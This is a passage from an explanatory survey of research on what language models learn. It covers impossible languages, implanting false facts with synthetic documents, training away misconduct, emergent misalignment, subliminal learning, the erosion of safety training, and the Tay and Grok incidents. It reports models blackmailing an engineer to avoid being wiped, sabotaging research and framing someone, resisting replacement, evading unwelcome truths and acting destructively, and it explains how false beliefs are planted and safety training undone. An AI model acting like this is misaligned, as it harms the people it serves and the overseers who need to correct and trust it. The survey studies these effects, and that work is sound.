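In these experiments, models learn harder languages more slowly or predict them less accurately, but seldom fail to learn them. In *Scaling Makes It Possible*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-2 had a perplexity of 23 on ordinary English and 43 on random shuffles. A model that had learned nothing and gave every token in GPT-2's vocabulary the same probability would score 50,257, the size of that vocabulary. In *When transformers learn "impossible" languages, what do they learn?*, Janarthan, Haley and Goldwater (2026) point out that the case for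 a human-like bias rests largely on sample efficiency, or how much training text a model needs.

Part of the difference also comes from the languages themselves. A random shuffle destroys information, so even a perfect predictor would do worse on it. If five words make sense in only one order, shuffling them leaves 120 possible orders, which raises the best possible perplexity by a factor of $120^{1/5}$, or about 2.6. A reversal or a fixed shuffle can be undone, so a predictor that knew the rule would do as well as on English. A gap in perplexity therefore shows a bias in the learner only when the change to the language can be undone.

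Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, make a similar objection to the random shuffles. They add that a fixed shuffle for each sentence length amounts to many different languages at once, which any learner should find harder than one. The no-free-lunch theorem implies that every learner must do badly on something, so they consider GPT-2's difficulties uninformative. They give more weight to its having learned several supposedly impossible languages almost as easily as English. But the same theorem rules out Chomsky's description of models as unlimited in what they can learn. The dispute is about whether models and children find the same languages hard.

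There is also a problem with the counting rules, which the linguist Tim Hunter points out in *Kallini et al. (2024) Do Not Compare Impossible Languages with Constituency-based Ones*. The experiment compared a marker straight after the verb with one four words later. A learner could find either position by counting, so the comparison doesn't test whether GPT-2 prefers rules about phrases.

### More languages and larger models

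Kallini and colleagues altered only English. In *Anything Goes?* (2025), Yang, Aoyama and colleagues trained GPT-2 small on 12 languages and on altered versions of each, using translations of the same sentences. In 11 of the 12, the real language had a lower average perplexity than all of its altered versions at every point they checked. In Italian, swapping each pair of neighbouring tokens lowered the perplexity very slightly, though the difference could easily be chance. For some languages, including French and Portuguese, the advantage of the real version shrank or stopped being statistically significant as training went on.

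The result was weaker across languages. GPT-2 had higher perplexity on real Russian, Turkish and Arabic than on English with its tokens shuffled in groups of three, so its perplexity isn't a reliable test of whether people could speak a language.

Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, found even less of a preference. They altered each of nine languages in six ways, and GPT-2 learned the real version better in 28 of the 54 comparisons, where chance would give 27. The count of 28 ignores the size of each difference, and most of the differences were very small. In seven of the nine languages, GPT-2 showed no preference for normal sentences over fully reversed ones. These results are hard to reconcile with those of Yang and colleagues, who used the same type of network and some of the same languages.

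Ziv and colleagues suggest that the conflict may come from technical choices, such as how they split text into tokens and how fast the network learned at the start. They argue that a real difference between possible and impossible languages shouldn't depend on such details. Results differ even for reversal alone. Kallini and colleagues found that it made little difference, Ziv and colleagues found that it often helped slightly, and *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) found that it more than doubled the final training loss, from 0.83 to 1.81. That study trained only one model on each language, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

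In *Can Language Models Learn Typologically Implausible Languages?*, Xu, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2026) tested languages that are merely unusual, and concluded that models tend to prefer grammatical patterns common among human languages. Bowers and Mitchell note that, in an earlier version of the study, the researchers acknowledged that errors in the altered texts might account for some or all of this preference.

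All of the GPT-2 experiments used networks that are small by current standards. Jia and colleagues also took larger models, already trained on a huge amount of ordinary text, and fine-tuned them, meaning they trained them further on a smaller set of altered English. The table shows how much higher perplexity was on each altered version than on its normal counterpart.

| Alteration | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2 (3 billion weights) | Qwen 2.5 (14 billion weights) |
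|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sentence reversed | +1% | −0.5% | – |
| Verb marker four words late | +33% | +13% | +1% |
| Every other token first | +30% | +15% | +10% |
| Fixed shuffle for each length | +58% | +37% | +17% |
| New random shuffle each time | +84% | +92% | +39% |

The larger models learned reversed English and the counting rule almost as well as normal English, much as Chomsky said they would. Jia and colleagues think that larger models rely more on meaning and less on word order. But those models had already been trained on far more English, and may have learned the altered versions by relating them to normal English. Size alone made less difference. Among the Qwen models, the gap for fixed shuffles stayed at about 22% from 0.5 billion to 7 billion weights, and fell to 17% only at 14 billion.

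No one has directly tested the human half of Chomsky's comparison. *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible* (2025) points out that raising children on an impossible language would be unethical, and that experiments with small invented languages can't remove the influence of the languages participants already speak. *Language Re-generation* (2026) notes that a language people can't acquire may still be a well-defined problem that a network can solve. None of the reversible alterations has stopped a language model from learning, which is consistent with Malach's theorem that a next-token predictor can learn any efficiently computable behaviour from suitable training text.

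### Implanting false facts

GPT-2 was untrained at the start of those experiments, but teaching a falsehood to a pretrained model requires overcoming what it has already learned. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) studied how far this is possible, using 24 false facts at four levels of plausibility.

| Grade | Example | What contradicts it |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Nothing the model has read |
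| Event before the data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | News reports |
| Subtle falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
| Blatant falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

They wrote several paragraphs of background for each fact, describing a world in which it was true, and tried three ways of implanting it in Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta with 70 billion weights. The first was *prompting*, which puts the falsehood in the instructions the model reads before a conversation and leaves the weights unchanged. A Claude model wrote 20 persuasive prompts for each fact, and the researchers used the one that worked best. The second was *direct editing*, which locates the weights that connect a subject to a fact and changes them. An edit might replace 350°F with 450°F as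 the usual temperature for baking a cake.

The third was *synthetic document fine-tuning*, which trains the model on machine-written documents that all presuppose the false fact:

1. A language model lists types of document that might mention the fact, such as news articles and textbooks, and thinks of specific examples of each.
2. It writes the documents, then checks and revises them.
3. The researchers fine-tune the target model on 40,000 of these documents, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

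The documents averaged about 500 tokens each, totalled 20 million tokens for each fact, and cost roughly $80 to generate. Each began with a short tag that was included in the model's input but that the model was not trained to predict. Without the tag and the web pages, the model tended to bring up its new fact in unrelated conversations. One model that had learned a false story about a drug for the nerve disease ALS mentioned the drug when someone asked for advice about a career in health policy.

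### Use, challenge and internal resemblance

A model can repeat a statement without believing it, so Slocum and colleagues looked for signs that it treated an implanted fact like knowledge from pretraining. They began with tasks where the fact mattered but the question didn't mention it. A model that had learned the wrong baking temperature might have to write software for an oven, answer questions about safety in a commercial kitchen, or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly hot ovens wear out. Another language model, Claude 4 Sonnet, judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one. The researchers excluded answers it judged ambiguous, so the results may overstate how consistent the models were.

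Prompting and synthetic documents both passed this test for most facts, while direct editing mostly failed. The documents were all in English, but the models gave matching answers to direct questions in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. This is strong evidence that a model can apply what it is taught to situations the teaching didn't include.

The researchers then tested whether the models would keep the belief when challenged. They told the model that someone had just trained it on something false and that it should answer from common sense. They also asked it to find the errors in a passage based on the false fact, and had Claude argue against the fact over four turns of conversation. Prompted models often gave up the belief. Models trained on documents usually kept it, except for some of the blatant falsehoods, and in debates they often tried to persuade Claude with details from the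 invented background.

Slocum and colleagues implanted six facts in Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, and let it use up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning. None of their methods for lengthening the reasoning consistently weakened the model's belief in these facts, and the model changed its position partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. The researchers caution that developers may not yet have trained models to question their firm beliefs, and that future models may be better at it.

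The model that had learned the false law of gravity shows that a belief can depend on the situation. The false law was an inverse cube law, under which doubling the distance between two objects cuts the pull between them to an eighth instead of a quarter. The model used this law to solve physics problems, but still identified it as false when the researchers asked the model to criticise a text that stated the law.

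In the last test, the researchers used a *probe*, a simple formula that classifies statements as true or false from the network's internal activity. They trained it on general knowledge and then applied it to the implanted facts. For most facts, it classified the implanted falsehood as true and the real fact as false, whether the researchers had implanted the falsehood with documents or only a prompt. Since prompted models often abandoned the same falsehoods when challenged, passing this test is weak evidence of belief.

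The researchers got a clearer result from a stricter probe of a smaller model, with 8 billion weights. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in the model, and added 20 ordinary facts for comparison. They trained the probe on 59 of the 60 facts, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each fact. Among facts implanted with documents, the probe detected none of the false events dated after the model's training data ended, and missed three of the five dated before. It could distinguish the subtle and blatant falsehoods from the truth. This doesn't prove that the model disbelieved them, because the synthetic documents used words for surprise much more often than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have detected traces of that.

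### Why some lessons go deeper

The best predictor of success was the probability the model assigned to the falsehood before training, which Slocum and colleagues measured with multiple-choice questions. This probability explained about 60% of the variation between facts on most of their measures, though the figure is approximate because they tested only 24 facts. The model's ratings of each fact's plausibility from 1 to 10 predicted success less well.

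In the language experiments too, models learned more easily when the lesson fit their design, as with GPT-2 and information locality, or what they had already read, as with Llama and gravity. Neither kind of bias set a firm limit on what they could learn. Models began to learn most false facts with between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and they learned the blatantly false ones better with more. Variety also mattered, as it did for robots. With the number of documents fixed at 40,000, drawing them from a wider range of ideas hardly changed the model's answers to direct questions, but it greatly improved the model's use of the fact in related tasks.

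In a comparison using six false facts and models with 1 billion to 72 billion weights, the larger models held the false beliefs at least as firmly as the smaller ones. AI systems have become far more capable since those experiments, so these results don't establish how easily someone could deceive the best models of late 2026.

Warning labels also had little effect. The researchers began every document with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false. Some versions of the notice also listed the false parts. The models could recognise the documents as false when asked, yet training on them still implanted all but the blatant falsehoods about as well as it did without the notice. A teacher therefore can't assume that a model will treat an example as bad just because it is labelled bad.

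An instruction to pretend did have an effect. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on conversations that presented the same falsehoods, but each began with an instruction to act as if they were true. The model no longer held the beliefs once the instruction was removed. It had learned to play a part, but its answers during training would have looked the same if it had believed the falsehoods. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that ordinary synthetic document fine-tuning may also produce role-play, or beliefs that appear only in some contexts. The same doubt applies when developers use such documents to teach values, as Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) did in *Model Spec Midtraining*, because a model that has learned to play a good character may behave just like one that has acquired good values.

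## Experiments that teach language models values and conduct

A developer can teach a language model good conduct by showing it examples or by explaining what makes the conduct good. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has done the most detailed comparison of these methods, starting from a case of blackmail.

### Training a model not to blackmail

In 2025 Anthropic tested language models from several companies in fictional situations where misconduct would help the model achieve a goal. In one, a model reading a company's email learned that a man called Kyle was having an affair and was about to wipe the model. Some models, including Claude 4, threatened to expose the affair unless Kyle cancelled the wipe.

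*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to train this behaviour away. The main measure was the average rate of misconduct in three tests, which tempted the model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4's rate was 22% before this training.

The researchers first fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 of its own responses to situations much like the tests. It had avoided misconduct in every one, yet the misconduct rate fell only to 15%.

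The researchers then changed the reasoning in the examples but kept the same kind of action. The model wrote the new responses with extra instructions to be honest, follow the rules and leave important decisions to people. The researchers deleted these instructions before training. The model resisted temptation in both sets, but it discussed the ethics of its choice more often in the new one. Training on the best version of the new set reduced misconduct to about 3%, and a larger set reduced it to about 1%.

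The most efficient training examples were conversations, very unlike the tests, in which a user faces a dilemma and asks the model for advice. In one, a security engineer at a power grid asks whether automated defences should be allowed to disrupt more of the network without human approval. The model asks what caused an earlier accident, suggests ways to speed up approval, and leaves the decision to the people responsible. In these conversations the model only talks and never has to resist a temptation itself, yet 3 million tokens of them worked as well as 85 million tokens of examples that closely resembled the tests and included ethical reasoning.

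| Lessons | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| No extra lessons | – | 22% |
| Resisting near-test temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning, larger set | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

In the last step of preparing these lessons, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have. When Kutasov and colleagues left this step out, the misconduct rate was 19%, hardly better than with no lessons, so the subject of the advice alone had little effect. They concluded that reasons matter more than actions. But the rewriting may also have improved the recommendations, so this comparison doesn't show whether better reasons or better recommendations reduced misconduct.

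### Falling back on pretraining

Kutasov and colleagues considered three possible explanations for the original misconduct: Anthropic's safety training accidentally rewarded it, it spread from training in other skills, or the safety training left a gap. They favour the third. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary conversations, while the tests let the model act by itself, for example by sending emails. They argue that a model reverts to what it learned in pretraining when safety training gives little guidance. Claude 4's pretraining text included many science fiction stories about badly behaved AIs, so the model continues the test as if it were another such story.

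One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the researchers gave the AI in the scenario a name other than Claude. Safety training had apparently tied good conduct to the Claude character, and the model partly dropped that conduct when it played a different one. Another is that further reinforcement learning reduced misconduct, which would be surprising if that training had been rewarding it. Misconduct also fell slightly faster when the researchers added descriptions of software tools to their training conversations, though none of the conversations required the tools. This fits the idea of a gap in the earlier training, which hadn't involved tools as the tests did.

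If pretraining is the source of the problem, more text of the same kind might correct it. The researchers therefore used synthetic document fine-tuning, the method that others have used to implant false facts. Claude wrote blog posts, podcast transcripts and other documents that discussed its constitution, along with stories about AIs that behave admirably. After training on a large mixture of these, and then on some general conversations, a model's rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. (The starting rate is higher than 22% because it covers only the blackmail test, and these models had received much less training in how to behave.)

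Many of the stories described ordinary difficult conversations, and none were about blackmail. The narrator explained what the AI was thinking and feeling as it decided what to do. Adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents reduced misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers wanted their characters to show good mental health, such as by staying calm under criticism, but they don't know whether this mattered or whether any stories about kind AIs would have worked.

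A model might learn to recite its constitution without following it. The experimental models that remembered the constitution better also blackmailed less, which Kutasov and colleagues take as a sign that the models had partly absorbed its content. But the models that had read more documents tended to do better on both measures, so remembering the constitution may not be what reduced the blackmail.

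The gains also survived reinforcement learning. The researchers trained several versions of a small Claude model to avoid harm, and the versions already trained on the documents stayed ahead. But this later training pushed in the same direction as the documents, so the result doesn't show what would happen if it rewarded something else. The researchers don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat on tasks that reward cheating. They experimented mainly on small and medium-sized models and can't fully explain why documents work better than conversations. Anthropic has used these methods on all its main models since Claude Opus 4.5, which showed no misconduct in the original tests, but it improved other parts of its training at the same time.

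### A reason, or just an extra sentence

De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) tested the value of reasons in a much simpler setting in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*. They trained a small model on maths problems whose answers always appeared in a box, then asked it other kinds of questions, such as what to buy someone as a gift. They intended the model to learn to box every final answer, but it did this in only 10.3% of these replies, so it had mostly learned a rule about maths.

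The figure rose to 94.5% when each training answer also included a sentence saying that the model always puts its final answer in a box. The result was similar when the researchers did not train the model to predict the boxed answers themselves. The model had learned to state the rule and, after writing it, tended to follow it.

However, de la Fuente and Conmy also tried replacing the reason with a sentence unrelated to boxes, which said that the question was one of a larger set of problems. The model then boxed 62.5% of its answers to other questions. Other irrelevant sentences gave between 21.5% and 62.5%, and they have no explanation for this. Stating the rule still worked best, but comparing examples with and without reasons can exaggerate the reasons' effect, because adding almost any sentence may help.

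Giving reasons had a similar effect with two more complicated traits, concern for animals and a desire to avoid being shut down. Models resisted replacement most when their lessons explained why their continued operation mattered. In one test, a model working at a university help desk recommended keeping itself available during an upgrade, although the user had only asked for a short note. Reasons can therefore make bad conduct carry over as well as good conduct.

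### When style and values point the same way

Sometimes a learner has to work out a person's reasons from their choices. Suppose a patient always picks doctors who take time to explain the options, and by chance these have all been family doctors. An assistant could conclude either that the patient values clear explanations or that the patient prefers family doctors. The same problem arose in the example of the red light that always had another car waiting behind it.

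In *Deep Value Benchmark*, Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested language models by showing them a user's choices between two AI assistants, in which a moral value always went with a superficial feature. For example, the user might always choose a formal assistant that avoids harm over an informal one that promotes justice. The models then had to predict whether the user would choose an informal assistant that avoids harm or a formal one that promotes justice.

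Nine models followed the value in only 30% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. Seeing 5, 20 or 40 examples made almost no difference, which makes sense because every example fitted both the value and the superficial features. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Asking the models to reason first lowered the figure to 25%, as their reasoning often mentioned the superficial features. When they were told to look for the underlying value, the figure was still only 33%.

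The result shows a strong bias towards surface features, but not that the models were wrong about the user, since either explanation could be true and some people do choose an assistant for its manner. Human volunteers predicted 91% of choices correctly in a related task, but the researchers had told them which value the user preferred, so their score can't be compared fairly with the models' results. The models were from 2024 and 2025 and saw the examples in a prompt, without any further training. Ashkinaze and colleagues were therefore measuring the inductive bias left by earlier training, and fine-tuning on the same choices might have had a different effect.

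### Opinions and the beliefs behind reactions

Real training data usually contains conflicting opinions. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when one side is better represented. They took survey questions that two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, usually answer differently, and fine-tuned models on 11 mixtures of the two groups' answers, ranging from 0% to 100% of one group's answers in steps of 10%.

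When most of the training examples gave one group's answers, the models gave that group's answers even more often than the examples did. Always choosing the most likely answer does not fully explain this, because the exaggeration also appeared in the probabilities the models gave to each answer. It mostly went away when the models reasoned before answering. The opinions also carried over to survey questions outside the training data, though less strongly.

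Training a language model on reactions to everyday events can teach it beliefs about itself, which are broader than opinions. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) based an experiment on the psychiatrist Aaron Beck's theory that people's beliefs about themselves shape how they react to events, what they notice and whether they try. The researchers chose six beliefs, such as being incapable or being lovable. For each, they collected about 340 short replies that someone with that belief might give to an event such as a late bus. The replies hardly ever named the belief. The researchers then trained a separate copy of each of ten models on each set.

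The models then answered a questionnaire about matters that the training hadn't covered, such as how to cope with a setback or why an event had happened. Each question had six possible replies, one for each belief, so choosing at random would match any given belief one time in six. After training, the models chose the reply that matched their trained belief 31% to 41% of the time, an increase of 14 to 24 percentage points. A general shift towards gloomy or cheerful answers explained only part of the increase.

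The training also affected other tasks. Copies trained on the reactions of someone who feels incapable answered "I don't know" to factual questions roughly three to six times as often as copies trained on the opposite belief, though both answered the same questions correctly when they had to choose an answer. Copies trained on reactions from a belief in their own worthlessness were less likely to say they needed something. Wu and colleagues had predicted both effects and found them in all five sets of models they tested. But the belief in being unlovable had no clear effect on conduct, and several other measures followed the general tone of the training rather than the particular belief. The researchers didn't test whether the beliefs survived long conversations or evidence against them.

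Presenting the same reactions as the thoughts of someone called Sam weakened the effect but did not remove it. One model's shift on the questionnaire fell from 22 points to 16.5. Similarly, models came to believe false documents even when the documents were labelled as false.

These results can be reconciled with the Deep Value Benchmark, where models followed a surface feature instead of the value, because that feature explained the benchmark's examples as well as the value did. Wu and colleagues' replies covered many different events and shared an underlying belief. When they mixed in replies from another belief, the model's preference for the original one weakened. Varied examples with a single source may thus teach a model that source, unless they always share a superficial feature, which models tend to learn instead.

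### Bad lessons that spread

The best-known case of models generalising a lesson too broadly is *emergent misalignment*, which Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They fine-tuned language models to write code with security holes without mentioning them. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. A user who said they were bored might get dangerous suggestions, and some models wrote that AIs should enslave humans.

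*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a control in which the same insecure code appeared as material for a computer security course. Most of the broader misbehaviour disappeared, so learning to write the code can't be what made the models hostile. They seem to have picked up the character of someone who would give another person faulty code without telling them.

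The same paper reports evidence for this inside the models. The models had patterns of internal activity associated with different characters before any fine-tuning, and bad lessons from four unrelated fields drew on a shared set of these patterns. Blocking the shared set during fine-tuning reduced the rate of broad misbehaviour from 27.7% to zero. Adding it to a model that had received no bad lessons made up to 45.4% of its answers harmful. Spreading the same number of bad examples over more fields made the broad misbehaviour worse, which fits the finding that varied examples teach what they have in common.

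Other work suggests that character is only part of the explanation. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the better models had learned the narrow lesson, the more widely they usually misbehaved. None of the training schedules they tried taught the lesson without causing wider misbehaviour. They also compared each fine-tuned model with its pretrained version, which had not yet been taught to act as an assistant. The two tended to give worse answers to the same questions, but the correlation was only about 0.3, which accounts for roughly 9% of the variation.

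Researchers also trained models on answers to chemistry questions from a public website. Training on the answers readers rated lowest caused the most misbehaviour, but even the highest-rated answers caused some. Good chemistry answers don't suggest a bad character, so part of the effect may come from new training overwriting old safety training. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the cause as still in dispute.

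### A favourite animal hidden in numbers

Models can also learn a preference from data that seems unrelated to it. Alex Cloud and colleagues gave a language model a favourite animal, such as the owl, and had it write lists of numbers. They removed any reference to the animal and trained a second model on the lists. After this training, the second model was more likely to name the same animal as its favourite. They called this effect *subliminal learning*.

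A toy model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, shows how this can happen. Its output is $a+b$ for prompts about numbers and $b$ for a question about owls, where a higher output means a stronger preference for owls. Both weights start at 0. Training a teacher to prefer owls raises its $b$ to 2, so its output for numbers also becomes 2. A student that also starts with $a=b=0$ then trains only to match the teacher's output for numbers. Gradient descent raises both weights equally until each is 1, so the student's output for owls rises from 0 to 1. A student that started with $a=2$ and $b=0$ would already match the teacher on numbers, so its output for owls would stay at 0.

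Cloud and colleagues proved more generally that if the student and teacher start with the same weights and the training steps are small, learning to match the teacher's outputs on any prompts never moves the student's weights away from the teacher's. They also found no transfer between models with different starting weights, which suggested that transfer requires a shared start.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, showed that it isn't necessary but helps a great deal. They used small language models with 160 million weights, available in versions with different starting weights or with the same pretraining data in a different order. They counted a student as having learned the preference only if it favoured the animal more than every comparable student trained on numbers from an unbiased model.

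| Shared by teacher and student | Students that learned the preference | Median increase among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Chance alone would rarely produce a figure above about 2% in the last row, so some preferences passed between differently built models, but the effect was usually tiny. A shared starting point gave a smaller advantage in another family of models.

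A teacher's preference apparently changes how often it writes certain numbers, and a student can pick up the preference partly from those frequencies. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that had the same frequencies but no meaningful order. These still produced 40% to 92% of the original effect in the first family of models, but only 5% to 36% in the second. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students may also acquire related traits, so checking only for the teacher's own trait can miss them.

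Opinions can pass between models in a similar way. Liu and colleagues had models with strong political or religious leanings answer school maths problems and other ordinary questions, then trained smaller models on the answers. The smaller models moved towards their teachers' opinions, even when the two came from different model families. These results complicate the real-teacher version of the claim, because a teacher can unknowingly pass on a lesson, and reading the teaching material may not reveal it.

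### Returning to old habits

A lesson in conduct is small compared with pretraining, and later training can undo it. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) called the tendency to return to pretrained behaviour *elasticity*, and compared it to two springs joined end to end. If someone pulls on them, the weaker spring stretches more. In their theory, a small amount of new training likewise disturbs what a model learned from each earlier dataset in inverse proportion to the dataset's size:

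$$|D_{\text{pre}}|\,\Delta_{\text{pre}} \approx |D_{\text{conduct}}|\,\Delta_{\text{conduct}},$$

where $|D|$ is the size of a dataset, $\Delta$ measures how much worse the model now fits it, and constant factors are left out. If pretraining used 2 trillion tokens and the lessons in conduct used 20 million, the model loses its fit to the lessons 100,000 times as fast. The theorem describes a model that learns from all the data together, though, while developers train in stages.

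Ji and colleagues saved three copies of a model at different points in its fine-tuning. They trained later copies on the answers of earlier ones, and earlier copies on the answers of later ones. Returning a model to its earlier behaviour was easier in all 27 comparisons, although sometimes by a very small margin. They also trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe conversations and then on a smaller number of unsafe ones. The models with the most safety training lost their safe behaviour fastest and ended up behaving worse than the others. The effect was stronger in larger models and in those with more pretraining, but the largest model in that comparison had only 7 billion weights.

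Even harmless training can weaken good conduct. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 3,000 examples chosen from a set of 15,000 ordinary instructions. Before this training, one of the models complied with 2.1% of attempts to get harmful help. It complied with 12.7% after training on a random selection, 18.4% after training on the examples that would change its weights most, and 5.8% after training on examples that would change them moderately. The most damaging examples were often questions paired with very short answers, where the model would normally have written a long one. Bach and colleagues think such examples pull a model back towards its pretrained state, but their direct evidence is modest, because the models trained on them were only slightly closer to their pretrained versions than those trained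 on random examples.

How a model first learns its conduct affects how well that conduct survives later training. In their work on midtraining, Li and colleagues taught models to accept impermanence, to make them less inclined to protect themselves. De la Fuente and Conmy found that harmless later training could erase this attitude while leaving the models' abilities intact. The attitude lasted better if the models had first been trained on documents about it, or if the original training had included ordinary answers written by the model itself.

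Existing opinions can also be hard to remove. Liu and colleagues found that a second round of fine-tuning on a balanced set of answers made a one-sided model roughly neutral. Training on pairs of better and worse answers left more of the old opinion in place, and a clear majority of opposing answers was needed to cancel it. Some models stayed one-sided under every mixture when trained with a type of reinforcement learning that compares several of the model's own answers. If a model gives the same answer every time, there is no better one to reward, just as the Minecraft agent couldn't learn from rewards it never reached. There is also evidence that a model's existing aims can affect what training achieves.

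### Preferences nobody meant to teach

Language models also have preferences that nobody seems to have taught them deliberately. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models choices between tasks and made them start on the one they chose, so that the choice had a consequence.

The models were more likely to choose the shorter of two versions of a task when the work was tedious, such as converting temperatures, than when it was creative, such as writing metaphors. This difference was larger in more capable models. The models also avoided questions whose honest answers the user wouldn't want to hear. Such questions scored 310 points lower than otherwise similar ones on the scale used to rate chess players, which means a model offered one of each would choose the unwelcome question only about 14% of the time.

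The researchers also let the models write about anything they liked. An AI system classified 84% of the essays as contemplative, and memory and attention were the most common subjects. The researchers then wrote questions that would lead to similar essays. Nearly every model preferred these questions to ones that people had posted online.

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues argue that developers had no reason to teach most of these preferences, since customers want AI systems to do tedious work. They suspect that models avoid unwelcome truths as a side effect of being trained to please users. But they couldn't compare the models with their pretrained versions, so they don't know at which stage of training the preferences appeared. Wherever the preferences come from, a developer who teaches a model good conduct is teaching one that already has preferences of its own.

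### Judging values by tests

All these experiments measure conduct in a limited number of situations, and even a perfect score doesn't rule out rare failures. A model that misbehaves in 1% of independent trials has about a 5% chance of completing 300 without misconduct, so 300 clean trials are good evidence that the true rate is below 1%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about 3 million clean trials, and even those would be weak evidence of how the model behaves in unfamiliar situations.

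Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on situations similar to the blackmail test, and its rate of blackmail fell almost to zero. But in situations very different from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which hadn't had that training. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on situations close to a test can hide a problem without solving it. They therefore put more trust in training that differs from the test but still improves the model's score, as the training on advice to users did.

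Most of these studies use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites evidence that the measured amount of emergent misalignment changes substantially when a different model judges the same answers, or when researchers change the cutoff for counting an answer as harmful. The usual measure can also fail to distinguish a hostile model from one that has only become less competent. Large differences between training methods, such as 15% against 3% on the same test, are more informative than the exact rate of misconduct.

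Better marking wouldn't settle what a model values, because different reward functions can produce the same conduct. But tests can rule out particular explanations, as moving the coin did in CoinRun. Kutasov and colleagues ran such a test by asking models the same questions in two ways. After training on the constitution, the models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what "you" think, and the difference remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. The models had learned much about the character Anthropic wanted, but they didn't yet consistently answer as that character when addressed as "you".

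## What systems in public use show

Once a developer releases an AI system, its users put it in far more situations than a laboratory could, including some that no researcher would have thought of. Their experience can expose failures that tests missed, but the causes are harder to learn. Anthropic could train two copies of a model on different lessons and compare them, but a released system has no such second copy to compare it with, and developers disclose only part of what they taught it. Driverless cars are a partial exception because researchers can compare them, at least roughly, with human drivers.

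*Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 complaints about AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves. In 43% of the complaints the agent did more than the user wanted, and in 17% it did something destructive. Nobody has verified the complaints, and a language model sorted them into categories. The collection leaves out tasks that went well, so it doesn't show how often agents fail. The 3,607 complaints would amount to one in about 2,800 tasks if users had given the agents ten million, but one in about 277,000 if they had given them a billion.

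### How much Tay learned

On 23 March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that wrote like a young American, on Twitter. Within a day Tay had posted racist and sexist abuse and Microsoft had taken it offline. People still cite the episode as proof that a machine comes to behave like whoever it interacts with.

Much of the abuse Tay posted involved no learning. If a user wrote "repeat after me", Tay would post whatever came next, and this copying did not change its policy.

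Some of the abuse came without such a request. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that Gervais had learned totalitarianism from Hitler, "the inventor of atheism". Tay may have picked this up from other users or put it together from the public data Microsoft had used to build it. Answers from a copy of Tay that had never interacted with those users, or a record of how each conversation had changed the program, would show which, but Microsoft published neither. Peter Lee, the Microsoft vice-president who apologised, blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability but didn't explain what the vulnerability was.

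Lee also mentioned XiaoIce, a similar Microsoft chatbot that about 40 million people were using in China. XiaoIce is a poor control for Tay because it had different users, used a different language and operated on a heavily censored internet. Tay is good evidence that developers shouldn't let strangers choose what a system is taught, but it doesn't reliably show how much a system can learn from them in a day.

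### Grok's instructions and Grok's training

Elon Musk's company xAI, now SpaceXAI, makes Grok, a chatbot that also answers questions on the social network X. Musk has complained that Grok's answers were too left-wing. The company can change them by editing the *system prompt*, the instructions it gives the model before each conversation, or by training the model further. Only further training teaches the model, because an instruction stops working when the company deletes it.

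The best-documented changes were to instructions. For several hours in May 2025, Grok brought up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised edit to the system prompt and began publishing its prompts. In July the company told Grok to assume that opinions in the media were biased, and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well supported. Two days later Grok was praising Hitler on X and calling itself "MechaHitler". In its apology, xAI attributed this to a change in the software around the model. The change was active for 16 hours and had brought in old instructions to reflect the tone of users' posts and not to worry about offending politically correct people. xAI said the model itself was not at fault.

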